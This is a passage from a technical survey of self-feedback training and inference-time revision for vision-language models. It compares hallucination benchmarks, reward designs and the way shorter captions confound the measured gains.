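| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL 7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the description reward accounts for 1.5 of the 10.7 points, and the rest comes from ordinary training on reference answers. For MiMo-VL, the description reward accounts for 3.5 of the 5.1 points.

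In *VisPlay*, He and colleagues present their method as competitive with training on labeled data, but their comparison mislabels two benchmarks. Their scores for labeled training are identical to those in the middle column's experiments, but they list 39.8 as the 7B model's score on MMMU, while Li and colleagues report 39.8 on the harder MMMU-Pro and 51.8 on MMMU. VisPlay reached 38.3 on MMMU, though from a lower starting score.

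It is less clear that the description reward makes the model look more carefully. Li and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge how often the model answered correctly after a description that had too little information to support the answer. They report that this rate fell from 10.1% to 9.8% for the 7B model, but the unweighted mean of the seven benchmark rates they list is 8.7% both with and without the description reward.

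The reward also has a loophole, because a description that states the answer passes the test whatever else it contains. For a question about the number of slats, a description could give the right number and mention a man on the bench who isn't there without being penalized.

### Agreement without looking

Venkatraman, Thawakar and several others who had built EvoLMM later published the main criticism of rewarding agreement. Their paper, *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models* (2026), argues that a model can reach agreement through language habits, without using the image much. In one of its examples, a skateboard rests on a metal ledge, but models trained with earlier methods said it was on a ramp, where skateboards often are. A model that gave this wrong answer every time would still agree with itself perfectly.

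How much harm this does depends on the reward. VisPlay and RISE filter out questions with unanimous answers, so a habit that produces a unanimous wrong answer survives, but training doesn't strengthen it. EvoLMM does strengthen it, because it compares each reward with a running average over past questions instead of with the other answers in the group. A unanimous wrong answer earns the maximum reward, which is above that average. All three methods strengthen a habit that produces a narrower majority, like the five slats.

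Venkatraman and colleagues tested whether agreement training improves visual understanding by applying the earlier methods to Qwen3-VL and scoring its captions with CIDEr. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches that of captions written by people, giving more weight to distinctive phrases. After EvoLMM training, the 2B model's CIDEr score on COCO fell from 21.54 to 20.84, and its accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, fell by 2.7 points.

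The caption result is weaker evidence than it appears. A fall of 0.70 is about one standard deviation of the untrained 8B model's score across three runs. EvoLMM also raised CIDEr on COCO for the 4B, 8B and 32B models. But on Flickr30k, another collection of photographs, it lowered the score at all four sizes, by 0.2 to 2.9 points.

The training images may matter as much as the reward. EvoLMM learns from charts and diagrams, which offer little practice with everyday scenes. VisPlay, which also rewards agreement but uses more varied images, improved CIDEr on COCO by 1.2 to 2.3 points at every model size. A cleaner test of the criticism would compare EvoLMM's reward with a visual reward by training on the same photographs with each.

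### VISE: moving the image and hiding the object

Venkatraman and colleagues propose VISE as an alternative to rewarding the model for agreeing with itself about an answer. The model picks a prominent object in the image, names it in a few words, such as "the red bicycle", and predicts a box around it. It receives two rewards for the box.

The first reward is for consistency when the image changes in a known way. The program mirrors the picture, crops it, or slightly rotates, scales and shifts it, and the model predicts a new box for the same object. The program also calculates where the original box should now be, and compares the two with a measure called generalized intersection over union:

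$$\text{GIoU} = \frac{\text{overlap}}{\text{union}} - \frac{\text{enclosing box} - \text{union}}{\text{enclosing box}} \qquad R_{\text{geo}} = \frac{\text{GIoU}+1}{2}$$

All the terms are areas, and the enclosing box is the smallest one that contains both boxes. Suppose the bicycle's box spans positions 100 to 300 on a horizontal scale of 1,000. In the mirror image it should span 700 to 900. If the model predicts 720 to 920 with the right height, the overlap is 180 wide and the union is 220 wide, so GIoU is 0.82 and the reward is 0.91. If the model predicts the original position, 100 to 300, the reward drops to 0.25.

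For the second reward, the program asks the model whether it can clearly see the object, then heavily blurs the area inside the original box and asks again. The reward is 1 if the model says yes before the blurring and no after, and 0 otherwise. A model that reports a bicycle simply because the scene suggests one would fail. The total reward is the average of the two.

The model could still get both rewards by drawing a box around the whole picture. The box would match its mirror image perfectly, and blurring everything inside it would hide the bicycle. A penalty for departing from the original model has to discourage this shortcut.

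Venkatraman and colleagues trained on 4,000 unlabeled COCO photographs. The table compares the results with EvoLMM for four sizes of Qwen3-VL.

| Size | CIDEr, untrained | CIDEr, EvoLMM | CIDEr, VISE | CHAIR_I, untrained | CHAIR_I, EvoLMM | CHAIR_I, VISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 21.5 | 20.8 | 38.4 | 13.2% | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 4B | 27.4 | 30.5 | 39.7 | 12.9% | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| 8B | 29.0 | 29.8 | 38.5 | 11.2% | 11.0% | 10.8% |
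| 32B | 33.5 | 34.0 | 42.2 | 10.9% | 10.7% | 10.4% |

For the 2B model, the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image fell by more than a third. The captions still mentioned 72% of the annotated objects, so the drop didn't come from leaving objects out. The share of captions that mentioned at least one absent object fell less, from 46.0% to 40.5%, and POPE accuracy rose from 89.0% to 90.0%.

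The rewards caused the caption gains. When Venkatraman and colleagues replaced them with random numbers, the 2B model's CIDEr stayed at 21.4. The blurring test accounted for most of the effect. Alone, it raised CIDEr to 35.5 and lowered CHAIR_I to 9.1%, while the consistency reward alone gave a CIDEr of 26.4 and a CHAIR_I of 11.9%. Training the 8B model on photographs from Objects365 instead of COCO gave almost the same results. The trained 2B and 4B models also attended slightly more to the image while generating text.

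At larger sizes, VISE has little advantage in hallucination over the methods it criticizes. For the 8B model, CHAIR_I is only 0.2 points lower than with EvoLMM. VISE's lead in captions over Vision-Zero also shrinks when Vision-Zero trains on real-world pictures, which brought the 8B model to a CIDEr of 37.4. VISE raised the 8B model's CIDEr by a third but lowered CHAIR_I by only 0.4 points, so most of the caption gain probably came from something other than fewer invented objects, such as wording or length closer to the human captions.

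## Selection, critique and revision at inference time

The methods described so far use feedback to change a model's weights, but a model can also use feedback on its own answers while its weights stay fixed. It can write several answers and select one, critique an answer, or revise one, usually after critiquing it. Selection can only return an answer the model has already written. Revision can add content that none of the earlier answers contained, but it can also make a correct answer wrong.

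### Selecting an answer with the model's own reward

In RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues take the selection score from DPO training itself. In DPO's formula for the reward, the term with $Z(x)$ is the same for all answers to one image and prompt, so it can't change their order. What remains is the log ratio of the trained model to the reference model, which is a sum over the answer's $T$ tokens:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

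where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. To score a finished answer, the trained model and the reference model both process it, and a program compares the probabilities they give to each token. There is no judging prompt. In the earlier example of the plate with broccoli, the carrots answer would score +0.3 and the fork answer −0.3, although the reference model had preferred the fork.

The ratio cancels what the two models have in common and keeps what preference training changed. A model's plain probability would be a poorer guide, because a typical error can be very probable. In Yu and colleagues' test on answers from LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, selecting by the 12B model's reward removed clearly more invented objects than selecting by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model.

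The sum has a weakness, which is that it depends on length. If training has made most of the tokens in an answer slightly less probable, every extra token lowers the total, and short answers win whatever they say. Yu and colleagues therefore divide by the number of tokens:

$$\bar r(y) = \frac{\beta}{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The invented numbers below show how the division can reverse a choice, with $\beta = 0.1$.

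| Answer | Tokens | Average log ratio per token | Reward as a sum | Reward divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 | −0.020 | −0.10 | −0.0020 |
| Long | 80 | −0.015 | −0.12 | −0.0015 |

The sum selects the short answer, although its average token scores worse.

Yu and colleagues measured the effect of the division by using the 12B model's reward to choose among 64 answers from LLaVA-1.5 7B. Without the division, the selected answers were on average 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples; with it, they were 3.9 words longer. The bias toward long answers may arise because an invented object that lowers the total by a fixed amount lowers the average less in a long answer than in a short one.

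This length test scored one model's answers with another model's reward, so it isn't self-feedback, and the bias could differ when a model ranks its own samples. If a model samples from its full distribution, the average log ratio of its answers equals its KL divergence from the reference model, which is never negative. The summed log ratio, when not divided by length, could then favor long answers instead.

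For the main test of self-feedback, the self-labeled 12B model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and its own length-normalized reward selected one.

| Measure | Single answer | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| MHumanEval, responses with any hallucination | 35.6% | 29.5% |
| MMHal-Bench, responses with a hallucination | 32.3% | 26.0% |
| Object HalBench, responses with an invented object | 4.5% | 4.5% |
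| Object HalBench, invented share of mentioned objects | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| RefoMB, trustworthiness win rate (99 questions) | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| RefoMB, overall win rate (99 questions) | 28.3% | 30.3% |

On MHumanEval, the number of responses with a hallucination fell from 52 to 43 out of 146. A drop of nine could be partly chance. The result on MMHal-Bench adds less support than it seems, because its 96 questions are also in MHumanEval. But no measure got worse, and the overall win rate on RefoMB suggests that the selected answers weren't less helpful. The Object HalBench score probably didn't change because training had already removed most of the errors it counts.

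The 7B model, which was trained on labels from the 34B teacher, still made more object errors, so it had more room to improve. Selecting the best of 32 answers lowered its hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 10.5% to 6.8%. The method requires generating 16 or 32 answers instead of one and scoring each with two models. It also doesn't help with yes/no or multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is a single token.

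### Corrections gained and lost

The value of a revision step depends on how many wrong answers it fixes and how many right answers it spoils. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *VISCO*, define a rate for each:

- $f$ is the share of wrong answers that become right.
- $s$ is the share of right answers that become wrong.

Their headline measure, the correction gain, is $f - s$. It treats the two rates as equally important, but their effect on accuracy depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If that share is $p$, accuracy changes by

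$$(1-p)f - ps$$

VISCO contains 1,645 answers to questions about images, of which 502 are wrong and 1,143 are right. Spoiling 1% of the right answers therefore affects more than twice as many answers as fixing 1% of the wrong ones. When GPT-4o revised these answers using its own critiques, its correction gain, the percentage of wrong answers fixed minus the percentage of right answers spoiled, was 28.8 points. The main results give only this difference, which is compatible with very different outcomes. The rates in the first two columns are hypothetical.

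| Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Corrections gained | Corrections lost | Net | Accuracy (69.5% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2% | 151 | 14 | +137 | 77.8% |
| 45% | 16.2% | 226 | 185 | +41 | 72.0% |
| 60% | 31.2% | 301 | 357 | −56 | 66.1% |

The last reviser fixes the most errors but still lowers overall accuracy. For InternVL2 8B, a small open model with a gain of 5.4 points, accuracy would rise only if revision made fewer than about 4% of the right answers wrong. Revision also gets riskier as models improve. If a model is right 90% of the time, the percentage of wrong answers it fixes must be nine times the percentage of right answers it makes wrong for accuracy to stay the same.

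VISCO uses two prompts. The first gives the model the full image, a question and an answer with up to five steps of reasoning. The model judges each step in isolation, explains any errors and says whether the final answer is right. The second prompt adds this critique to the same material and asks for a new answer. Most of the models had no special training as critics. The original answers came from a fixed set of seven VLMs, so VISCO mainly tests how well models critique other models' work.

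Eight of the 18 general-purpose open models had a negative correction gain when they used their own critiques, including LLaVA-NeXT 7B (−8.7) and LLaVA-OneVision 72B (−10.2). With critiques written by people, every model had a positive gain, and these two reached +40.3 and +33.4. Wu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is critique rather than revision. The comparison is somewhat biased toward that conclusion, because the human critiques also state whether the final answer is right, which tells the model which answers to leave alone.

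When critiquing, all the models called answers and steps incorrect less often than the human annotators did, and LLaVA-NeXT 34B did so for only 5.7% of them. The models' critiques were worse for perception tasks than for reasoning tasks, while people found perception slightly easier to critique. After finding one error, the models tended to assume that later steps were wrong too, even when those steps didn't depend on it.

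### Asking the model to look again

In the simplest form of revision, a user tells the model to review its answer and the model writes another, with no separate critique. This often fails in text models. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes an influential finding by Huang and colleagues that language models largely can't correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. The survey also reports that revision in literary translation mostly improves fluency and style and does less to correct the meaning.

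Untrained VLMs behave similarly. In *Can Feedback Enhance Semantic Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models?*, Liao, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) asked models to name the contents of marked regions in an image, then told them to "Carefully review and refine your answer." After three rounds, GPT-4V's accuracy on 488 regions from ADE20k, a collection of crowded scenes, fell from 40.4% to 23.0%, so at least 85 of its roughly 197 right answers became wrong. Across four models and two image collections, accuracy fell in seven of the eight cases.

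Models trained to reason step by step don't reliably improve when prompted to correct their answers. In *Sherlock*, Ding and Zhang (2025) gave three such models a correction prompt three times in a row. Averaged over eight benchmarks, LLaVA-CoT's score went from 63.2 to 63.0 and Mulberry's from 63.9 to 63.8. LlamaV-o1's fell from 63.4 to 48.2, but the correction prompt didn't fit the format it had trained on, so the drop is weak evidence about its judgment.

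Ding and Zhang also planted an error in the first half of a solution and let the model continue. On MathVista, LLaVA-CoT and another reasoning model, VL-Rethinker, wrote a word such as "wait" or "however" in only about a tenth of the continuations. Of the solutions with such a word, LLaVA-CoT got 28% right and VL-Rethinker 64%. These words are therefore weak evidence that a model has found its mistake.

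In *Reflect-R1*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL 7B reflect on its answers to questions about long videos without looking at any new frames. Its accuracy on LongVideoBench fell from 48.6% to 42.0%, so more than one in eight of its correct answers became wrong. They suggest that the model relies too much on what it has already written because it has nothing independent to check that text against during reflection.

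### Training a model to criticize and revise

One remedy is to teach revision as a skill. Lee, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Volcano*, trained LLaVA-1.5 to follow this sequence:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It gets the image, the question and its answer, and writes feedback on the answer.
3. It gets the feedback as well, and rewrites the answer.
4. It sees the old and new answers as options A and B, in random order and without the feedback, and picks one.

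If the new answer wins, the model critiques it next. The process stops when the old answer wins or after three rounds. The model receives the whole image at every step but no new view of it.

The model writes its own critiques at inference time, but its training was not self-feedback because GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the example critiques. GPT-3.5 Turbo worked from object lists, captions and reference answers, without seeing the images. The reference answers also served as the example revisions.

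The last step turned out to be essential. The table shows the results for the 7B model on the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench.

| Output | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 before this training | 55% |
| Volcano's first answer | 52% |
| Volcano's revised answer, always accepted | 56% |
| Volcano's choice after up to three rounds | 49% |

Accepting every revision raised the number of hallucinated answers from 50 to about 54, so revision introduced hallucinations into at least four answers. Letting the model choose between the initial and revised answers lowered the number to about 47. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than at producing right ones, which is the generative–discriminative gap. The evidence is thin because the loop produced only about three fewer hallucinated answers than the model's first attempts.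 The loop also raised the average response time from 2.7 to 5.8 seconds.

Lee and colleagues found that Volcano attended to more of the image while writing feedback than while writing its first answer. In one example, Volcano first described a pot as red, the color of the berries inside it, then corrected this to silver in its feedback. But they measured attention only in cases where the revision had improved the answer, so it is unknown whether Volcano attended less to the image when its feedback made the answer worse.

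Ding and Zhang's own method, Sherlock, leaves out the written critique. In each of three rounds, the model gets the image, the question, its previous solution and an instruction to improve it. Training started from Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and 20,000 annotated solutions. The model learned to turn a worse solution into a better one. The loss concentrated on the part of the solution after a chosen step, so that the model wouldn't learn to rewrite correct steps.

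The model then produced its own preference pairs from 5,000 unlabeled questions per round. It corrected each solution three times. Agreement served as the sign of quality, as in majority voting, so the last correction became the preferred solution if all three had the same final answer. To create the rejected solution, the program kept the start of the original solution and had the model finish it from a noisy image.

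The finished model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 64.1 to 65.4 when it corrected itself. Its HallusionBench score rose more, from 48.7 to 51.2. These are net changes, so they don't show how many correct answers it changed to wrong ones. Learned correction improved accuracy without new visual evidence, but it was barely more accurate than a majority vote over eight independent solutions, which reached 65.1 and took about twice as long.

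Critiques from outside models had mixed results. Those from LLaVA-Critic lowered the trained model's average to 62.9, while those from Qwen2.5-VL 7B raised it to 64.9. An outside verifier was more useful for deciding when to stop revising. On MathVista, always making three corrections raised accuracy from 52.0% to 54.0% and took 13.2 hours of GPU time. When a separate model checked each solution, passed on its criticism and ended the process once it judged a solution correct, accuracy reached 55.9% in 8.7 hours. Stopping early saves computation and keeps correct answers from being revised further, if the verifier recognizes them.

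### Giving the model something new to look at

Liao and colleagues got better results from models without further training by changing the image used for the check. After the model named a region, a program cropped the image to that region and gave the same model a yes/no question, such as whether the crop contained a window. If the answer was no, the next prompt stated that an expert had rejected "window" and requested another name, with the region marked in the full image. In one example, a model's answer changed from "toilet" to "bathtub" and then to "sink", which was correct.

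The table compares this check with the plain request to review. In the last column, a program with access to the annotations flags the incorrect names.

| Accuracy on ADE20k | First answer | Told to review | Cropped self-check | Perfect feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 35.9% | 28.5% | 40.3% | 53.2% |
| ViP-LLaVA 13B | 35.9% | 25.7% | 36.5% | 53.1% |
| CogVLM | 16.0% | 9.1% | 18.6% | 22.1% |
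| GPT-4V | 40.4% | 23.0% | 42.4% | 53.3% |

The cropped check helped all four models, though it helped ViP-LLaVA only slightly. It changed two things at once, giving the model a closer view and a simpler question. It also used some outside information, because human annotators had drawn the regions.

Perfect feedback helped far more, partly because it never sends a correct answer back for revision. It also gives the model several more guesses and stops at the first correct one, an advantage no self-check can match. Even so, LLaVA-1.5 had the wrong name for nearly half of the regions after five rounds, so part of the difficulty is finding a better answer after learning that the first was wrong.

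Wu and colleagues' method, LookBack, improves critiques in a similar way without cropping. The model checks the claims in each reasoning step, much as in RLAIF-V, but uses the results in its critique instead of for training. LookBack raised GPT-4o's correction gain from 28.8 to 34.9 points and InternVL2 8B's from 5.5 to 11.7. Both models also gave more "incorrect" verdicts. The method helped less with reasoning errors, which a model can't always settle by looking at the image again.

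Newer systems bring in other networks. *Kestrel* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connects Qwen3-VL 8B, without further training, to SAM3, a network that finds and outlines every instance of a named object. Qwen3-VL answers the question and restates its answer as claims that can be checked. SAM3 then supplies outlines, boxes and enlarged crops, along with short written findings such as the number of instances. Qwen3-VL labels each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided and gives a confidence score. It may change its answer only if the evidence meets thresholds between 0.82 and 0.90, and the cycle runs at most three times.

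On the 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images, the versions of this procedure compare as follows.

| Version | Accuracy | Net answers gained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B alone | 87.37% | |
| Plain self-revision | 87.44% | 6 |
| Claim checks and cautious revision, without SAM3 | 87.58% | 19 |
| SAM3's visual evidence only, without checks | 87.50% | 12 |
| Full procedure without the confidence rule | 89.30% | 174 |
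| Full procedure | 89.45% | 187 |

Plain self-revision did no harm here, unlike in the earlier tests, but it barely helped. Nearly all of the gain depends on SAM3. For a question about whether an object exists, SAM3's written finding is practically the answer, so the result is mostly evidence that a detector can correct a VLM. Mao and colleagues report that few of the changes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The confidence rule contributed only about 14 of the 187 net corrections, perhaps because SAM3's evidence was already reliable enough. The full procedure took 18.75 seconds per question, 24 times as long as a single answer.

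Reflect-R1 combines new evidence with training. The model first answers a question about the whole video and retrieves the frames that seem most relevant. It then answers again using only those frames, without access to its first answer, and may respond "I don't know". Finally, it receives both answers, searches the video again and gives a final answer. Unlike SAM3's findings, the evidence comes from the same input, but the second answer can't simply copy the first.

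The training rewards penalized the model for turning a right answer into a wrong one. A right final answer received a reward of 1. A wrong one received −1 if either earlier answer was right, and 0 if both were wrong. When the researchers trained all the stages together from the start, the model learned to copy its first answer, so it never corrected its mistakes. They therefore stabilized the first stage before training the others with it, and calculated the GRPO advantage separately for each stage. The final answers were more accurate than the first ones by 2.82 percentage points on LongVideoBench and 1.41 on VideoMME. The rewards used reference answers, and a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the initial training examples, so the model didn't learn to correct itself from self-feedback alone.

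Chen and colleagues see the same shift across text models. By 2026, almost every new revision system in their survey based its criticism on an outside signal, such as running code or retrieving documents. They add that unaided revision still has some value when the model can check its answer against explicit constraints. A model's output doesn't always show the outside source. *Bridging Modality Disconnect in Self-Reflection via Closed-Loop Visually Grounded Verification* (2026) describes training data in which a language model rewrites a teacher's verdict, "Your answer is incorrect", as a first-person realization. The trained model appears to discover its own errors, although it learned to do so from examples in which a teacher had found the errors.

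## Shorter and less detailed image descriptions

Most of the evidence so far consists of hallucination scores, which a model can improve by saying less, even if it recognizes objects no more accurately. Suppose each object mentioned is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A description with $n$ mentions then contains at least one error with probability $1-0.9^n$, which is 52% for seven mentions and 34% for four. Dropping three of the seven mentions at random would lower CHAIR_S by 18 percentage points.

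CHAIR_I would stay at 10% in this example, so it is less sensitive to the number of mentions. But it counts repeated mentions, so a model can lower its score by repeating objects that are in the image. If a caption mentions a bicycle and a bench that are in the image and a man who isn't, a third of its mentions are wrong. If it then mentions the bicycle and the bench twice more each, only a seventh are. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, found that more than half of the object mentions in captions by LLaVA-1.5 7B and several models trained from it repeat a kind of object already named. For LLaVA-1.5 7B itself, 14.4% of mentions were wrong, but 26.4% of the distinct kinds of object were.

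*Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) gives a real example close to the calculation. Training the original LLaVA to stop sooner made its descriptions 31% shorter. CHAIR_S fell from 35.4% to 27.0%, but CHAIR_I fell only from 13.8% to 13.2%, so the model was still wrong about nearly the same share of the objects it mentioned. Recall (the share of annotated objects mentioned) fell from 64.8% to 57.1%.

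The effect also works in reverse. Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on 10,000 detailed descriptions by the much newer Qwen3-VL 8B. The share of its AMBER descriptions that contained a hallucination doubled, from 31.2% to 62.7%, while the share of mentioned objects that were invented rose only from 7.6% to 9.2%. If errors are roughly independent, the model must have mentioned about twice as many objects per description as it did before training.

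### When a model should stop

Cutting the end of a description removes more errors than cutting at random, because invented objects are more common in later sentences. Jiang and colleagues used their hallucination detector to compare short and long descriptions from the same models. At about 10 tokens, 89% of InstructBLIP's descriptions were free of hallucination, compared with 56% of LLaVA-1.5's. At 80 to 85 tokens, the ranking reversed, with 36% for InstructBLIP and 45% for LLaVA-1.5. A comparison that doesn't control for length can therefore favor either model.

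Like Liu and colleagues, Yue and colleagues trace the problem to training descriptions with more detail than the model can see. They measured the probability that LLaVA-1.5 7B would end its description, by producing the end token, after each sentence. This probability rose when they covered the image with noise, and fell when they placed a second image beside the first or hid the first 30 tokens of the description from the model. The model thus seems to compare what it has written with what it can see, and to stop when little is left to describe.

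Ordinary training works against this. Wherever the reference description continues, the loss makes stopping less probable, even if the model has nothing more to report. Yue and colleagues therefore leave the end token out of the calculation at those positions. The probability of the correct next token $y$ becomes

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j \neq \text{end}} e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_j$ is the model's raw score for token $j$. Where the reference does end, the ordinary loss applies, so the model still learns to stop.

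After brief training on LLaVA's instruction data, LLaVA-1.5 7B wrote descriptions that were 24% shorter. CHAIR_S fell from 50.0% to 36.8% and CHAIR_I from 15.4% to 11.3%, while recall fell only from 77.1% to 74.3%. MiniGPT-v2's descriptions became 29% shorter with no loss of recall. The last quarter of such descriptions apparently contains few real objects that the model hasn't already named.

Stopping sooner reduces invented objects more than other kinds of error. When Yu and colleagues tested this method, 40.3% of responses on Object HalBench contained an invented object, compared with 54.5% for the original LLaVA-1.5. On MHumanEval, where people judge every kind of hallucination, the difference was only five responses out of 146. About two thirds of that test consists of questions that often have short answers, which have no long ending to remove.

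Removing early errors can also prevent some later ones without shortening the description. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), removing invented objects from the second sentence made later sentences less likely to mention invented objects and more likely to mention real ones.

### Word counts don't explain the CSR results

CSR trains LLaVA-1.5 on sentence scores from CLIP and the model's own probabilities. It is a good test case because Zhou and colleagues report the average caption length after every round.

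| | 7B, words | 7B, CHAIR_S | 13B, words | 13B, CHAIR_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.0 | 48.8% | 89.7 | 48.3% |
| Round 1 | 80.6 | 26.6% | 98.9 | 36.0% |
| Round 2 | 82.6 | 23.0% | 105.0 | 36.0% |
| Round 3 | 83.3 | 21.0% | 107.8 | 28.0% |

Before training, 51.2% of the 7B model's captions were free of invented objects. If errors are spread evenly over the text, making the captions 9.5% shorter should raise this share to $0.512^{0.905}$, or 54.6%. CHAIR_S, the share of captions with invented objects, would then be about 45%, but it was 26.6% after the first round. A concentration of errors near the end of captions can't explain the difference either, because the missing words would have had to contain errors at nearly six times the average rate. For the 13B model, the same calculation predicts that CHAIR_S would rise to about 55% by the third round, but it fell to 28.0%.

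So CSR doesn't work by making captions shorter, but it could still work by making them less detailed, since a model can fill the same number of words with repetition and general remarks. For two images in *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), captions from three models contained answers to exactly the same questions about the content but differed greatly in length. Nearly a third of one caption was a closing summary. In *CapProbe* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 561 tokens per image and GPT-5.5 wrote 222, but Gemini's captions had only about half as much information per token.

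### Coverage in STIC and OSCAR

AMBER's coverage score is a more direct measure of detail. Chen and colleagues report it for their own method, OSCAR, and for several others.

| Model | Coverage | Descriptions with a hallucination | Invented share of mentioned objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 49.6% | 31.2% | 7.6% |
| STIC | 52.1% | 35.8% | 7.6% |
| SIMA | 47.4% | 26.1% | 6.4% |
| OSCAR, round 1 | 46.0% | 22.1% | 5.6% |
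| OSCAR, round 3 | 45.7% | 17.2% | 4.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.9% | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| OSCAR 13B, round 1 | 45.8% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| OSCAR 13B, round 3 | 47.6% | 8.0% | 2.6% |

STIC trains the model to prefer careful descriptions over deliberately bad ones. The trained model mentions more objects, but the share of mentions that are invented didn't change. More of its descriptions therefore contain at least one error, which makes STIC look harmful if one reads only the third column.

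With both OSCAR and SIMA, models mention fewer of the objects actually in an image. Almost all of OSCAR's drop in coverage came in the first round. After that, hallucination kept falling while the 7B model's coverage stayed about the same and the 13B model's recovered by 1.8 points. At least by this measure, mentioning fewer objects can't explain the later improvement.

### Why counting rejected claims favors short answers

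Some labeling methods favor answers with fewer claims. RLAIF-V, for example, takes a point off an answer for every claim the labeler rejects, so an answer with more claims has more chances to lose points. Suppose one answer has four claims and another has eight, and the labeler rejects each claim with probability 0.2. Although the answers are equally reliable per claim, the short one gets the better score 58% of the time and the long one 17% of the time. The rest are ties, which produce no training pair, so the short answer is preferred in about 77% of the pairs.

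Yu and colleagues counter this by dropping pairs in which the preferred answer is too short, until the average lengths of the preferred and rejected answers differ by less than one word.

They also tried scoring answers by the percentage of claims rejected. In the example above, this would make the contest nearly even, with the short answer winning 53% of the pairs. But padding an answer with true claims lowers its percentage, so an answer with two false claims out of ten scores better than an answer with one out of four. In their experiments, counting the rejected claims worked better.

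| Score | Agreement with people | Object HalBench, responses with an invented object | MHumanEval, responses with any hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of claims rejected | 83.3% | 27.1% | 53.4% |
| Number of claims rejected | 96.7% | 13.3% | 41.8% |

The agreement figures may again come from very few pairs, but the difference after training is large. Yu and colleagues don't report coverage for either version, so it's unclear how much of the count's advantage comes from answers with fewer claims.

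The length filter controls the number of words but not the number of claims. RLAIF-V ignores opinions when it splits an answer into claims, so a remark about the peaceful atmosphere adds words without risking a penalty. Lee's measurements of the released 7B model, which learned from the labels of the larger LLaVA-NeXT 34B, are consistent with this. Its captions were slightly longer than those of the original LLaVA-1.5 (93 words against 90), but they named an average of only 2.2 kinds of object, compared with 3.2 for the original.

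Work on video captions has found a similar effect with rewards. In *EVA-Cap* (2026), a reward for covering all events lengthened captions from 633 to 748 tokens, while the hallucination rate stayed at about 8 per 1,000 tokens. Adding a reward for precision shortened the captions and reduced total hallucinations, but the model missed more events and the hallucination rate rose to 8.9 per 1,000 tokens.

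### Comparing models at equal coverage

Lee ran the most direct test of how much of the improvement comes from saying less. The test measures how well the original LLaVA-1.5 7B would score if it mentioned no more of the real objects than a trained model does. Lee added a constant to the raw score of the end token, which made LLaVA-1.5 stop sooner. With greedy decoding, the result is the beginning of its usual caption. Lee chose the constant on half of the images so that its recall matched the trained model's, then compared the two models on the other half.

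The test covered four public models trained from LLaVA-1.5 7B. Of the three in the table, only CSR uses self-feedback, though CLIP also contributes to its labels. CHAIR-DPO builds its preferences from CHAIR scores.

| | LLaVA-1.5 7B | RLAIF-V | CHAIR-DPO | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per caption | 90 | 93 | 78 | 75 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 68.4% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| CHAIR_I | 14.4% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 5.5% |
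| CHAIR_I of LLaVA-1.5, stopped at the same recall | | 7.7% | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| Share of the gain that stopping reproduces at equal recall | | 61% | 77% | 86% |
| Share of the gain that stopping reproduces at equal length | | 0% | 14% | 22% |

Cutting LLaVA-1.5's captions to CSR's length reproduced about a fifth of CSR's improvement in CHAIR_I, but cutting them until they mentioned only as many of the real objects as CSR's do reproduced most of it. On a second set of 500 images, cutting to equal recall reproduced 58% of the improvement for RLAIF-V, 61% for CHAIR-DPO and 74% for CSR. Across the two sets, these three models were still between 1.3 and 5.0 percentage points of CHAIR_I better than LLaVA-1.5 at equal recall. The fourth model, HA-DPO, had no measurable improvement left.

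On AMBER, stopping early reproduces all of CSR's improvement but only a fifth of RLAIF-V's, because RLAIF-V lost little coverage there. The AMBER results also allow a rough check on OSCAR, which Lee didn't test. When LLaVA-1.5 7B stops early enough that its coverage falls to 45–47%, 4.3–4.7% of the things it mentions are invented. OSCAR's 7B model scores almost the same, with 4.5% invented at a coverage of 45.7%. But Chen and colleagues' untrained model had lower coverage than Lee's, and if we compare the loss of coverage instead, stopping early would reproduce about two thirds of OSCAR's gain.

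OSCAR's 13B model did better than this, losing 3.3 points of coverage while the share of its mentions that were invented fell by 59%. Stopping the 7B model early at the same loss of coverage would lower that share by only about a quarter. Omission can't easily explain Han and colleagues' result for LLaVA-1.5 7B either, because hallucination fell by more than two thirds while coverage hardly changed.

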